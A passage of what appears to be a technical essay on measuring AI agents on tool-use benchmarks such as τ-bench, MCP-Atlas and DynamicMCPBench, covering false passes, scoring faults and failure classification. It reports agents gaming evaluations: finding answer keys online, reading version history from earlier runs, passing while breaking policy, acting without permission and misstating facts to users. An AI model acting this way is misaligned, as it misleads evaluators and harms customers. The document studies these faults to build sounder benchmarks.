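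People also disagree about what counts as a policy violation. In Im's study, the two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in 65% of runs. They then met and decided to call a run compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.306. Cao and colleagues' gate would fail many runs in which the agent corrected a mistake.

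The violation rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a tool that checks transcripts against the agent's instructions found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) with perfect τ²-bench scores. A common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which occurred in 128 of the 140 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions forbid this, but it may not affect the customer. Using a narrower definition, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), cited by Im, found hidden policy violations in 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data in the airline domain. The gate treats a harmless slip and an unauthorised charge alike, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk instead.

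Faults in the benchmark caused some of the violations. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel. GPT-5 refused and eventually offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. The benchmark passed the run because the database was unchanged, but the judge recorded a broken promise. With one more turn, the agent would have made a legitimate booking and the benchmark would have failed the run. The agent also committed a real violation by trying to transfer the customer after she refused. Four of Mistral's 14 execution errors also arose from the way the simulation ended.

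At least one "violation" may have been necessary to pass. The judge marked Mistral down for changing a destination from LaGuardia to JFK, which the policy forbids. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a later audit of τ²-bench, describes a task whose official solution makes what appears to be the same change.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem also appears in another benchmark and with newer models. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs and broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921, or 28%. The most common fault was acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the most outcomes (81.6%), but 36% of its successful runs broke a rule, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The share of successful runs that broke a rule also rose with difficulty,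 from 11% in the easiest settings to 45% in the hardest, so a benchmark that moves to harder tasks may record more corrupt success.

### Which false passes carry over to MCP tasks

Most read-only MCP tasks have no company policy for an agent to break or misquote. In the manual review, those two faults made up 65% of GPT-5's errors, 78% of Kimi's and about half of Mistral's. Most of the corrupt successes by GPT-5 and Kimi therefore have no close counterpart in a benchmark like MCP-Atlas. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate has only four checks when there is no policy.

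Misreported data also matter less in MCP-Atlas, because it scores the answer itself. A wrong departure time would fail the claim that covers it, whereas τ-bench mainly scores the database, so an agent can tell the customer the wrong time and still pass. An invented fact can still go undetected in MCP-Atlas if no claim covers it. The rates from τ-bench are therefore a poor guide to how many successes on read-only tasks are corrupt.

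Other kinds of false pass carry over fully. An agent can guess the right answer, especially when there are only a few options, as in the hall example, or recall it from its training data. Neither kind of pass provides evidence that the agent can use the tools.

An agent with a search or browser server may also find the answer key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases. Web-browsing agents opened the benchmark's dataset on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, and agents in security tests found the solutions in blog posts. Agents can also learn from what earlier runs leave in the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. A builder can block known copies of the answers, start every run from a clean environment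 and keep some tasks private.

Unwanted side effects can occur wherever agents can change data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks that compares the whole database with the expected state. Of 79,853 failed runs, 43.3% contained an unintended change and 25.4% lacked an expected one, so at least about 18% had an unintended change and nothing missing. A script that checked only for the expected changes could have passed many of those runs. Failures were also hard to recognise from the agent's behaviour, because in 67% of them the agent had changed some data, seen no error in the last tool output and announced that it was done.

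### Correct answers that the key rejects

False failures often come from errors in the answer key. In DynamicMCPBench, human reviewers judged only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that scoring against these answers would wrongly penalise about one task in five, and they use this to justify scoring effects rather than answers.

If no agent could pass a task with a wrong key, a perfect agent would score 79%. Two agents with true success rates of 95% and 85% would score about 75% and 67%, so the errors would narrow the gap between them. The effect could be smaller in practice, because a partly wrong key may leave most of a task's claims correct. A wrong key can also cause false passes, since an agent that repeats the reference agent's mistake will match it. This would favour models that resemble the one that wrote the key.

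The 79% figure shows that nobody should use an agent's unedited answers as an answer key, which is a narrower conclusion than DynamicMCPBench draws. It doesn't show that answer scoring fails when experts write and check the claims, as they did for MCP-Atlas. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on whether a reference answer was correct (0.65 on a measure that corrects for chance). Scoring effects still produced wrong results, since half of the runs scored as failures in DynamicMCPBench's own human review were good.

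### Scoring errors that appear only with stronger agents

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, rose from 42% to 95% after a change of agent software and corrections to the scoring. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the team that runs the leaderboard, reports the effect of each change. Replacing the team's own software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78%, about two-thirds of the total gain. Correcting the scoring for false failures and a broken task added the other 17 points.

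The scoring faults affected nine tasks. When the team built the benchmark, they ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. Some tasks gave exactly the same result every time, so the range left no room for rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team reread the agent's answers to eight tasks and marked them correct. They removed the ninth task because its dataset's web address no longer worked.

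Nobody noticed most of these faults while the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to trigger them. The scorer then rejected correct answers from stronger agents, which sometimes used methods the team had not expected. A benchmark can therefore seem sound when published but become less accurate as agents improve. Builders should recheck the best agents' failures whenever scores rise sharply.

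Rereading only failures biases scores upward, because it can correct false failures but not false passes. Regrading one model by hand also gives it an advantage over models whose answers nobody has reread. Correcting scores fairly means changing the scoring rule and applying the new rule to every model's saved answers.

The effect of the agent software also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 44% to 62% with Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the team's original software. No single choice of software would have been fair to every model, and correcting the answer key would not have revealed this problem.

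### When the agent finds a better solution

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task even though it used a loophole to find a better solution. Anthropic does not identify the loophole, but Cao describes one that would fit. The airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets any customer change to a different cabin. An agent can therefore upgrade the ticket and then modify the flight, and the policy does not specify whether this is allowed.

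Two of the tasks that Cao audited depend on this gap. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 together passed 1 of 12 attempts at one task and 6 of 12 at the other. When the maintainers revised the tasks for the next version, τ³-bench, they allowed the workaround in one and prohibited it in the other, without changing the policy.

It is debatable whether such a failure is false. The customer gets the desired flight, but the airline may see the upgrade as a way around its rule. If so, a pass would be a corrupt success. The answer depends on what the policy's author meant, which the scorer cannot determine. The remedy is to clarify the policy or, if both readings are reasonable, to accept both results.

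Cao found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depended on ambiguous rules. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its attempts at these tasks and 64.5% of the rest, while the gap for the other two models was only about 5 points. Leaving out the seven tasks increased GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The size of this effect is uncertain because each model made only 28 attempts at the ambiguous tasks. In one clear case, GPT-5 issued exactly the $150 certificate that the answer key required but failed because it had changed the flight first. It had read the policy as requiring that change before any compensation, which is a reasonable reading.

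Kirgis and colleagues applied a broader test to τ-bench and found errors in 25 of its 50 airline tasks, including conflicts with the policy, unclear instructions and faults in the data or scoring. Without these tasks, average pass^5 for 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was automatic, because the search for errors began with tasks that agents almost never passed. The two averages imply a pass^5 of under 2% on the 25 removed tasks, and removing equally hard tasks with no errors would have had the same effect. The team's manual check of each suspected error is better evidence that the tasks were faulty.

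An MCP benchmark can have the same problem without any policy document. The MCP-Atlas task about advertising asks for one campaign but requires details of three. Anthropic advises builders to write each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to keep a reference solution that passes every check. It also considers a task that no strong model ever passes more likely to be broken than hard. In DynamicMCPBench, 31% of the tasks were not solved by any of the 24 models. Tasks whose reference run did not meet their requirements were 4.3 times as likely as the others to be in this group, so the unsolved tasks are a good place to start looking for errors.

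### Checks that keep result scoring

The builder can reduce most of the false passes that carry over to MCP tasks without scoring the agent's path. For tasks that change data, the builder can compare the whole state before and after the run and fail any change that the task does not allow. In the hall example, a provisional hold that has lapsed is harmless, but a changed or deleted booking for another club should fail the run. The list of allowed changes needs as much care as the list of forbidden ones, or the scorer will reject legitimate extra work, as τ-bench would have done with GPT-5's $186 booking. Some effects, such as a sent email, do not appear in the database, so the harness must check its record of tool calls for them.

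A very simple check can catch serious errors. Im stored one fact for each task, whether the agent should change any data, and compared it with whether the agent did. The check caught all 11 runs in the labelled sample in which an agent made a forbidden change. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed 10 or 11 of them, even with the policy in its prompt. The strongest judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

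The simple check does not test whether an expected change was the right one, and it wrongly passed 21.6% of all runs. τ²-bench's full database comparison also caught all 11 forbidden changes and had far fewer false passes. The simple check is therefore most useful where a benchmark scores only the final answer but gives agents tools that can change data.

To find tasks that agents can pass by guessing or from memory, the builder can run each task without tools. The builder has several strong models attempt the task several times each and scores their answers as usual. If a model passes, the builder rewrites or removes the task. This is fairer than failing agents for answering from memory, which may be sensible for a well-known fact. A stricter test withholds one server at a time. If a task is meant to combine weather and booking data but an agent can pass it without the weather server, the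 task does not measure whether the agent can combine the two.

Repeated attempts help filter out guesses, but not answers the agent remembers from training. An agent that picks one of two days at random has only a one in eight chance of being right on all three attempts, while an agent that remembers the day may be right every time. Asking for a detail that is hard to guess, such as the price of the hall, also helps rule out guesses. The builder should repeat the test for each new generation of models, because their training data may include the benchmark itself or facts that were missing from earlier models' training data.

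A do-nothing baseline, an agent that stops immediately, should score close to zero, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that it scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. In many airline tasks the right response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. Because this agent behaves the same way every time, its airline pass^k is also 38% for any number of attempts. That is higher than the airline Pass^4 that Cao and colleagues reported for Kimi (28%) and Mistral (18%), although the task sets may not be identical.

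In an MCP benchmark, the baseline would reveal tasks that an agent can pass without changing any data. The builder can then require a correct explanation of the refusal as well as an unchanged database. Benchmarks that score the final answer need a different baseline, an agent that returns everything it can retrieve. According to the same work on τ-bench, an agent can pass some tasks by returning all the data, because the scorer only looks for a short required text. A scorer that checks for required claims and ignores additions has a similar weakness. A limit on answer length would make this strategy harder.

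## Finding causes from patterns in the failures

An end-to-end score shows that a run failed but not why. A builder who does not want to score the agent's path can still look for a failure pattern, which is a regularity in which tasks, claims or kinds of call fail, seen across many runs. The evidence for such patterns comes in three forms:

- **Score patterns** use only the results and what the builder already knows about each task, such as its length or the servers it needs.
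- **Log counts** come from a program that goes through the action trace and counts events such as errors, retries and required tools that the agent never called.
- **Judged categories** come from a person or an LLM judge who reads the run and names the cause of the failure.

Analysing score patterns is the only approach that doesn't need traces. The failure figures published for MCP-Atlas are judged categories, because the classifier sees the agent's trajectory as well as the correct answer, so they don't show that failure analysis can replace reading traces.

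### Clues in claims and task labels

In the advertising task, GLM 4.5 satisfied both claims about the paper but missed all three about the campaigns, whose data were in Notion. The scores alone suggest that the agent got no data from the Notion server, and the transcript confirms that it never queried that server.

Other explanations would fit the same marks. Notion might have been down, or the agent might have sent it a bad query, or the agent might have found the campaigns but left them out of its answer. Results from other models help narrow down the explanations. GPT-5 satisfied all five claims, so the task was solvable and Notion held the data. If every model had missed the same three claims, the builder should have suspected the server or the answer key first.

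A failure in one task is weak evidence of its cause, but a builder can label each claim with the server that supplies it and compare results across tasks. Bandi and colleagues list Notion as a required server in 75 tasks. If an agent missed the Notion claims in most of those tasks but satisfied the other claims in them, it would be far more likely to have a general difficulty with Notion than to have made dozens of unrelated mistakes.

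Labels for whole tasks are less precise. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 71.5% of the data analysis tasks in MCP-Atlas and 55.8% of the coding tasks, and the other models show a similar gap. Bandi and colleagues suggest that coding and finance tools need more exact arguments, such as date formats and stock symbols. That could explain the gap, but so could harder questions or stricter claims.

Chain length has the same problem. In DynamicMCPBench, the success rate fell from 39% on the shortest chains to 23% and then 13% on longer ones. The replay may have caused part of this fall, and longer tasks also tend to have more checkpoints to miss. Agents failed 61% of the shortest chains, so length cannot explain most of those failures.

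Kamiński and colleagues also compared types of task. Agents solved about 40% of the tasks built around a confusing tool name or a tempting wrong tool, but only about 14% of those that required choosing between servers or feeding one tool's output into another. This suggests that combining tools is harder than telling them apart, but the types also differ in length, and we can't separate the two effects from the scores alone.

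### Changing one condition at a time

A controlled change is better evidence of a cause. If the same models attempt the same tasks under two conditions, differences between tasks cannot explain the change in score.

Kamiński and colleagues did this with 150 tasks, split equally among short, medium and long chains. Agents normally received a short list that included every tool they needed. In the other condition, a search step compared the task prompt with all 1,168 tools in the catalogue and gave the agent the eight closest matches.

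| Model | Menu with every needed tool | Eight tools found by search | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 21.3% | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.7% | 24.7% | 18.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.0% | 24.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen | 54.0% | 30.7% | 23.3 |

Each percentage comes from one attempt per task and has a margin of error of about 8 points. But all four models did worse, and Qwen's score fell by a similar amount, 20.6 points, in an earlier sample of 150 tasks.

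The team also traced most of the fall to searches that missed a needed tool. When the search returned eight tools, they included an acceptable one for every required effect in only 48% of tasks. Across all search settings, only one of the 1,905 attempts made without a needed tool succeeded. When the search found every needed tool, the four models solved between 40% and 53% of tasks, even under the stricter rule that all three attempts must succeed.

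MiniMax M3's score fell by 8 points when it was shown the whole catalogue and by 20 when it relied on the search. Tools missing from the search results therefore lowered the score more than a long list of tools did. The builder can find this without reading transcripts, by comparing the tools each task needs with the tools the search returned.

The search also hid differences between models. The strongest model lost the most, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3.

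Mo and colleagues made a similar change in LiveMCPBench. When each search returned one tool instead of five, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 61 of the 95 tasks instead of 75, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Returning ten tools gave the same score as five, and using different software to compare descriptions reduced the total by only two tasks. Mo and colleagues conclude that the search method is the main bottleneck. The experiment shows that the agent completes fewer tasks with a worse search, but not how many of the remaining 20 failures a better one would prevent. To find that out, they would have to give the agent the right tools directly, as Kamiński and colleagues did.

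A change in score is much harder to interpret when several test conditions change at once. In April 2026, Scale replaced the 20-turn limit in MCP-Atlas with a budget of 100 tool calls, added retries for temporary errors and upgraded the judge. Gemini 3 Pro's published score rose from 54.1% to 70.3%, while o3 Pro's rose only from 43.6% to 44.5%. About a third of Gemini's earlier failures therefore probably came from the old harness or judge, but the scores do not show which of the changes mattered.

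### Counts from the action log

Log counts require the action trace, but not the reasoning trace or a judge. The next table lists the diagnostics that Bandi and colleagues define for MCP-Atlas. The last column applies them to the failed run on the advertising task. In that run, the agent called arXiv once and the memory server twice, whereas the reference trajectory uses one arXiv tool and two Notion tools.

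| Diagnostic | Formula | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery precision | calls to required tools / all calls | 1/3 |
| Discovery recall | required tools used at least once / required tools | 1/3 |
| Schema and type correctness | calls with a valid, well-typed output / all calls | 3/3 |
| Parameter correctness | similarity of the agent's arguments to valid ones | not published |
| Error rate | calls that return an error / all calls | 0/3 |
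| Recovery rate | errors followed at once by a successful retry or alternative call / errors | undefined |
| Efficiency | number of calls, and number of duplicates | 3 and 0 |

The values for correctness and errors hold only if the memory server's empty results did not count as errors. The error rate of zero rules out a technical fault, and the recall of 1/3 shows that the agent missed two of the three required tools.

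Precision and recall are less reliable when an agent takes a different route. An agent that read the campaign data with another Notion tool could give a perfect answer and still score low on both. Schema correctness and error rate measure the same thing, because as defined they always add up to 1.

Bandi and colleagues report that agents recovered from about 60% of errors on average. Error rates reached 45% on financial servers, often because of strict rules for dates and stock symbols. The public harness does not include these diagnostics, so other builders have to write their own.

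A builder could also use the log to sort failed runs automatically, placing each in the first group that applies:

1. The agent called no tools.
2. It never called a required tool or a known equivalent.
3. It called a required tool but got only errors from it.
4. Every required tool returned a result, but the answer was still wrong.

Someone still has to read the runs in the last group, because it mixes well-formed queries for the wrong thing with mistakes in writing the answer. The first group needs no reading, and it may be large. "No tools called" is the most common specific failure in MCP-Atlas and accounts for an average of 36.0% of each model's failures.

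An agent that made no calls might have answered from memory, asked a question or refused, and the count does not separate these cases. Scale describes agents that give up "without realizing tools are available", but an empty log cannot show that this was the reason. Scale gives models no system prompt to shape their behaviour, so a builder could add an instruction to use the tools and see how many of these failures disappear.

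Kamiński and colleagues classified failures automatically across 54,000 runs. They counted unmet checkpoints rather than failed runs:

| Type of failure | Share of unmet checkpoints |
|---|---|
| A required value never appeared ("incomplete aggregation") | 49% |
| The agent never reached a required tool | 32% |
| The arguments were wrong | 18% |
| The agent called the right tool on the wrong server | 1.5% |

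Across the 24 models, the rate of incomplete aggregation had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of tasks solved. A run fails whenever it misses a checkpoint, so one figure is bound to fall as the other rises. The correlation therefore does not show that teaching agents to gather more values would fix the failures.

Any count of failures also includes the scorer's mistakes. Some of the values counted as "missing" probably come from good runs that DynamicMCPBench wrongly fails, so the builder should check a sample of failures before looking for causes.

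Some causes appear directly in the harness's records. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, identifies timeouts, exceeded turn limits and overfull context windows mainly from these records, and uses an LLM classifier to identify the other causes from the trajectory. This division is sensible because using a classifier for causes that the software has already recorded can only add errors.

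### Categories assigned by a reader

For MCP-Atlas, Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each failed task to one of four categories:

- **Tool usage:** the agent chose the wrong tool, gave it bad arguments, made calls in the wrong order or called nothing.
- **Task understanding:** it stopped early, missed part of the request or misread it.
- **Response quality:** the calls were correct but the final answer was inaccurate or invented.
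- **Logical errors:** the agent reasoned badly about the outputs or took the wrong branch of a conditional task.

These are the results for four of the 13 models, as shares of each model's failures:

| Model | Tasks failed | Tool usage | Task understanding | Response quality | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.7% | 47.5% | 36.0% | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 51.0% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
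| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 56.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 68.1% | 56.7% | 30.3% | 8.5% | 4.5% |

After "no tools called", the most common specific failures were completing only part of the task (25.8%) and giving a tool incorrect arguments (14.2%). The mix varied by subject. Tool usage errors made up 71.0% of failures on coding tasks but 45.5% on data analysis, where mistakes in the final answer were more common than elsewhere.

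Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The shares for all 13 models follow the order of their pass rates exactly, which is a smoother pattern than one would expect from classifying hundreds of failures per model. The "no tools called" figures for the five subject areas also average 32.6%, not 36.0%, and weighting them by the number of tasks does not remove the difference.

Scale still published essentially the same ranges after updating its leaderboard. The best model there now fails about 12% of tasks, so the categories describe the failures of older models under the old scoring.

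LiveMCPBench used human annotators instead of a judge to sort the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 into query errors, retrieval errors, tool errors and others. Nearly half were retrieval errors, in which the agent sent a suitable query but the search didn't return the right tool. That share is based on about 50 to 60 failed runs, so its margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

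The boundary between a query error and a retrieval error is also debatable. In one example, the search did not match a request to convert a YouTube video to MP3 to a downloader whose description mentioned extracting audio tracks. Mo and colleagues attribute the failure to the search, but a more persistent agent might have tried different words.

Yin and colleagues identified seven types of error in LiveMCP-101:

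| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Planning and orchestration | Ignoring a requirement; answering without the needed tool; planning without acting; choosing the wrong tool |
| Arguments | Syntactic errors (malformed); semantic errors (well formed but wrong for the task) |
| Output handling | Misreading a correct tool output |

Semantic errors were the most common. They affected 16 to 25% of all runs by the best models and more than 40% of runs by weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. Syntactic errors were negligible for the strongest models but affected 48% of runs by Llama 3.3 70B. Yin and colleagues suggest that Llama had little training on MCP calls.

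In the first three planning errors, the agent makes no relevant call, so they can look identical in the action trace. Yin and colleagues separate them partly by the model's visible reasoning, such as whether it recognised the requirement or kept rewriting its plan. A classifier cannot reliably tell these errors apart when the provider withholds the reasoning, so a model with hidden reasoning could appear to ignore requirements more often than it does.

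The four benchmarks disagree about the main cause of failure:

| Benchmark | How the agent gets its tools | Who or what assigns the cause | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Short menu | LLM judge | Tool usage: 56.7% of failures |
| LiveMCPBench | Search | People | Retrieval errors: nearly half of failures |
| LiveMCP-101 | List of 76 to 125 tools | Analysis of the logs | Semantic errors: 16 to 25% of runs by the best models |
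| DynamicMCPBench | Short menu | Program | Incomplete aggregation: 49% of unmet checkpoints |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in set-up. MCP-Atlas cannot have retrieval errors because its agents do not search for tools. The percentages are also calculated from different totals, so they do not show which cause is most common among MCP agents in general.

### Turning shares into rates

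A share of failures can mislead when models fail at different rates. Response quality accounts for 11.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and only 6.5% of GPT-4o's, which makes Opus look worse at writing the final answer. To compare the models, the builder has to multiply each share by the model's failure rate:

- Claude Opus 4.5: 0.110 × 37.7% = 4.1% of all tasks
- GPT-4o: 0.065 × 92.8% = 6.0% of all tasks

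Opus therefore has fewer failures of this kind. The next table converts all four categories. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

| Model | Passed | Tool usage | Task understanding | Response quality | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 17.9% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 28.3% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 20.0% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
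| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 60.8% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 3.2% |

Even these rates make GPT-4o look better than it is. It failed at tool use or task understanding in most of its runs, so it seldom had the right material for a final answer. A fairer comparison includes only the runs in which the model had that material.

This requires an assumption, which is that the categories are successive stages. A run must first clear tool use and task understanding together, and it can then fail only through response quality or logic. If P is the pass rate and Q and L are the rates of those last two failures, the share of runs that fail after clearing the first stage is:

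(Q + L) / (P + Q + L)

For Opus this is (4.1 + 2.1) / (62.3 + 4.1 + 2.1), or 9%. It is 16% for GPT-5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 56% for GPT-4o.

Bandi and colleagues conclude that models generally succeed once they use the tools and reach the final answer. On this calculation, Opus does, but GPT-4o still fails more than half the time at that point. The tasks on which GPT-4o gets that far are probably easier, so the gap between the two models might be wider on equally difficult tasks.

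The stage assumption is a simplification, because the judge chose the dominant cause of each failure rather than the earliest, and an agent can make a logical error before it chooses a tool. But moderate labelling errors would not close the gap. Even if half of GPT-4o's late failures belonged in the earlier categories and Opus had twice as many late failures as recorded, the figures would still be 39% for GPT-4o and 17% for Opus.

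Converting shares of failures into rates across all tasks does not always change the conclusion. Failures of task understanding make up 35.5% of failures on basic tasks, such as search and maps, but 21.0% on coding tasks. Bandi and colleagues give pass rates by subject for nine models, which on average failed 55% of the basic tasks and 65% of the coding tasks. Failures of understanding therefore occur in roughly 20% of all basic tasks and 14% of all coding tasks. They are less common in coding by either measure, although failed tool calls may be hiding some of them.

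The figures in LiveMCP-101 are already shares of all runs, and converting them to shares of failures would hide a difference between models. GPT-4.1 mini failed 82% of its tasks and made semantic errors in more than 40% of its runs, so these errors make up about half of its failures. GPT-5 failed 42% of its tasks. If its rate of semantic errors is in the range for the best models, they make up between 38% and 60% of its failures. The two models would look similar in a table of failure shares, although GPT-4.1 mini makes semantic errors roughly twice as often.

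### How reliable the labels are

These calculations depend on correct labels. Bandi and colleagues had three people classify 100 failed tasks, and the judge agreed with the majority on 78% of them. A judge that chose "tool usage" every time would have agreed on about 57% of a typical sample. If the people and the judge both used each of the four categories at its average rate, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.62.

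A sample of 100 would also contain only about 13 failures in response quality and logic combined, so the test provides little evidence of how well the judge recognises the two categories the stage calculation depends on.

Most of the disagreements concerned failures that fitted several categories, such as a missing tool call that also showed an incomplete grasp of the task. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) measured how much such overlap can affect the classification of failures. An LLM judge looked for several types of failure in 12 models' answers to mathematics questions. A program then tested for the types in a fixed order and assigned each failure the first type that matched. Half of the failures (50.1%) fitted more than one type, and swapping the order of two tests changed the most common type for 11 of the 12 models. The type Beesetty was studying accounted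 for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order.

The judge's instructions also affected how it classified failures. Native speakers of the 11 languages in the test agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly at all on whether it showed this type of failure (0.093). A second set of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first (0.659), so people could apply the category. When the same judge model received the instructions given to the native speakers, its agreement with the second set rose to 0.636.

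In two of the translations, a missing clause had made the reference answer wrong, and the judge often attributed the resulting "errors" to the models. Beesetty's questions involved no tools, so the figures don't apply to MCP agents. But MCP-Atlas also assigns a single label to each ambiguous failure, and different wording might have moved many of these failures between the "tool usage" and "task understanding" labels.

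Labels tend to be more reliable when they describe something visible. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two LLM judges agreed on 90.3% of outputs with no failure, but never on the category for a single early error that spreads unnoticed. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) reports 80% agreement between two judges on the label "wrong reasoning", but a kappa of only 0.17. Annotators for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found it easier to label failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the report, than failures that required them to judge the agent's thinking.

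Reviewers can agree well when using detailed categories. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a person and an LLM reviewer reached a kappa of 0.72 on failures described in the literature and 0.81 on failures from GitHub. However, an LLM suggested candidate labels during annotation, which may have raised the agreement.

A judge that agrees with people may still have missed the cause, because people can misread a run too. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) created failures with known causes. They took successful runs by web, coding and general-purpose agents, inserted one of ten kinds of fault into each, and checked the results by hand, ending with 303 runs. They then asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to name the kind of fault and the step where it occurred.

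| Method | Correct kind of fault | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole run at once | 18–21% | 2–4% |
| Structured analysis | 42–46% | 28–31% |

The ten kinds of fault were about equally common, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. Giving the plain judge the correct solution to the task made little difference, and GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o. These results are relevant to MCP-Atlas because its classifier is also given the correct answer. The MCP-Atlas judge is probably more accurate than the plain judge, because four broad categories are easier to tell apart than ten and inserted faults may be less natural than real ones. But its 78% agreement with people does not mean that it found the true cause of 78% of failures.

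The structured method turns the run into a graph of linked steps and checks separately for each kind of fault. It then picks the failure that best explains the result. This took about 25 seconds for a run of 4 steps, and about 750 seconds and 242 model calls for a run of 120 steps. A builder could reasonably do that for a sample of failures, but even the better method named the wrong kind of fault more than half the time.

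Locating the first mistake is also hard in naturally occurring failures. The standard test set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the step at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. *FALAT* (2026) correctly identified the step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated agent systems and 29.1% of runs by hand-built ones.

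Some of these misses come from different definitions of a cause. Bi and colleagues look for the most consequential failure, which can come later than the first mistake. If an agent misreads a date, fails to check it and then books the hall, one method may identify the misreading as the cause and another the missing check. A builder should decide which kind of cause the labels are meant to identify before measuring accuracy.

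If each failure can have several labels, the builder doesn't have to choose just one. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent tasks, two people marked whether each of 18 possible failures occurred in a run, and the team adjusted the LLM judge's instructions over 14 rounds to make its labels match theirs. The builder can then report the share of failed runs with each label, although the shares will add up to more than 100%. Multiple labels would also show how often problems with tool usage and task understanding occur in the same run, which can't be determined from the MCP-Atlas table.

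### What failure categories leave out

Even with perfect labels, early errors hide later ones. GLM 4.5 never queried Notion, so we can't tell from its run whether it would have noticed the three-way tie. Once a developer fixes the search for data, a previously hidden type of failure may appear. Bandi and colleagues interpret the larger share of late failures in strong models as a shift in where models struggle, but part of that shift is due to more runs getting that far.

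A builder can test for hidden errors without the stage assumption. The reference trajectory contains the tool outputs needed for the answer, so the builder can give each model these outputs and ask for the final answer. This tests directly how well each model combines the outputs, using the same tasks for every model. Similarly, naming the right server in the prompt would show how many failures come from not finding it. Both tests use only the final answer, so they apply equally to models whose reasoning is hidden.

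Failure categories also miss corrupt successes, because the classifier examines only runs that failed. In MCP-Atlas, that excludes 62.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs. A program can count errors and forbidden calls in successful runs just as easily, but it can detect a false statement to the user only if the builder gives it something to compare the statement with.

Finally, the categories do not separate wrong beliefs from careless calls. Suppose an agent holds the hall for 13 June, the dry day. It may have thought that the club wanted good weather, or it may have understood the request and copied the wrong date. Either way, the run contains the same semantic error in the same call. The developer would need to fix the agent's reading of the request in the first case and add a check on arguments in the second.

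The reasoning text, if available, may suggest which explanation is right, although it can be misleading. The builder can also restate the request more clearly and run the task several times. If the agent then consistently chooses the 12th, it had probably misunderstood the original wording. If it still sometimes chooses the 13th, carelessness is more likely. Each test covers only one suspected cause, so the builder needs some idea of what went wrong before choosing what to change.

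## Running the benchmark and checking transcripts

Harness settings can change a score as much as switching models does. ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, is an extreme case. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and calls the test saturated, meaning it has almost no room left to measure progress. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model got this score in OpenAI's own harness and scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every provider. A builder should therefore choose the settings before the first run, apply them to every model and publish them with the scores.

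### Settings to fix before a run

| Setting | What to decide | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Maximum number of calls, turns, tokens and minutes | A tight limit stops agents that search widely; a loose one lets them try every tool |
| Retries | Which errors the harness retries, and how often | Without retries, a brief outage counts as the agent's failure |
| Tool format | Which tools the agent sees, how the harness describes them, and whether the model may send several calls at once | Models differ in how well they handle each format |
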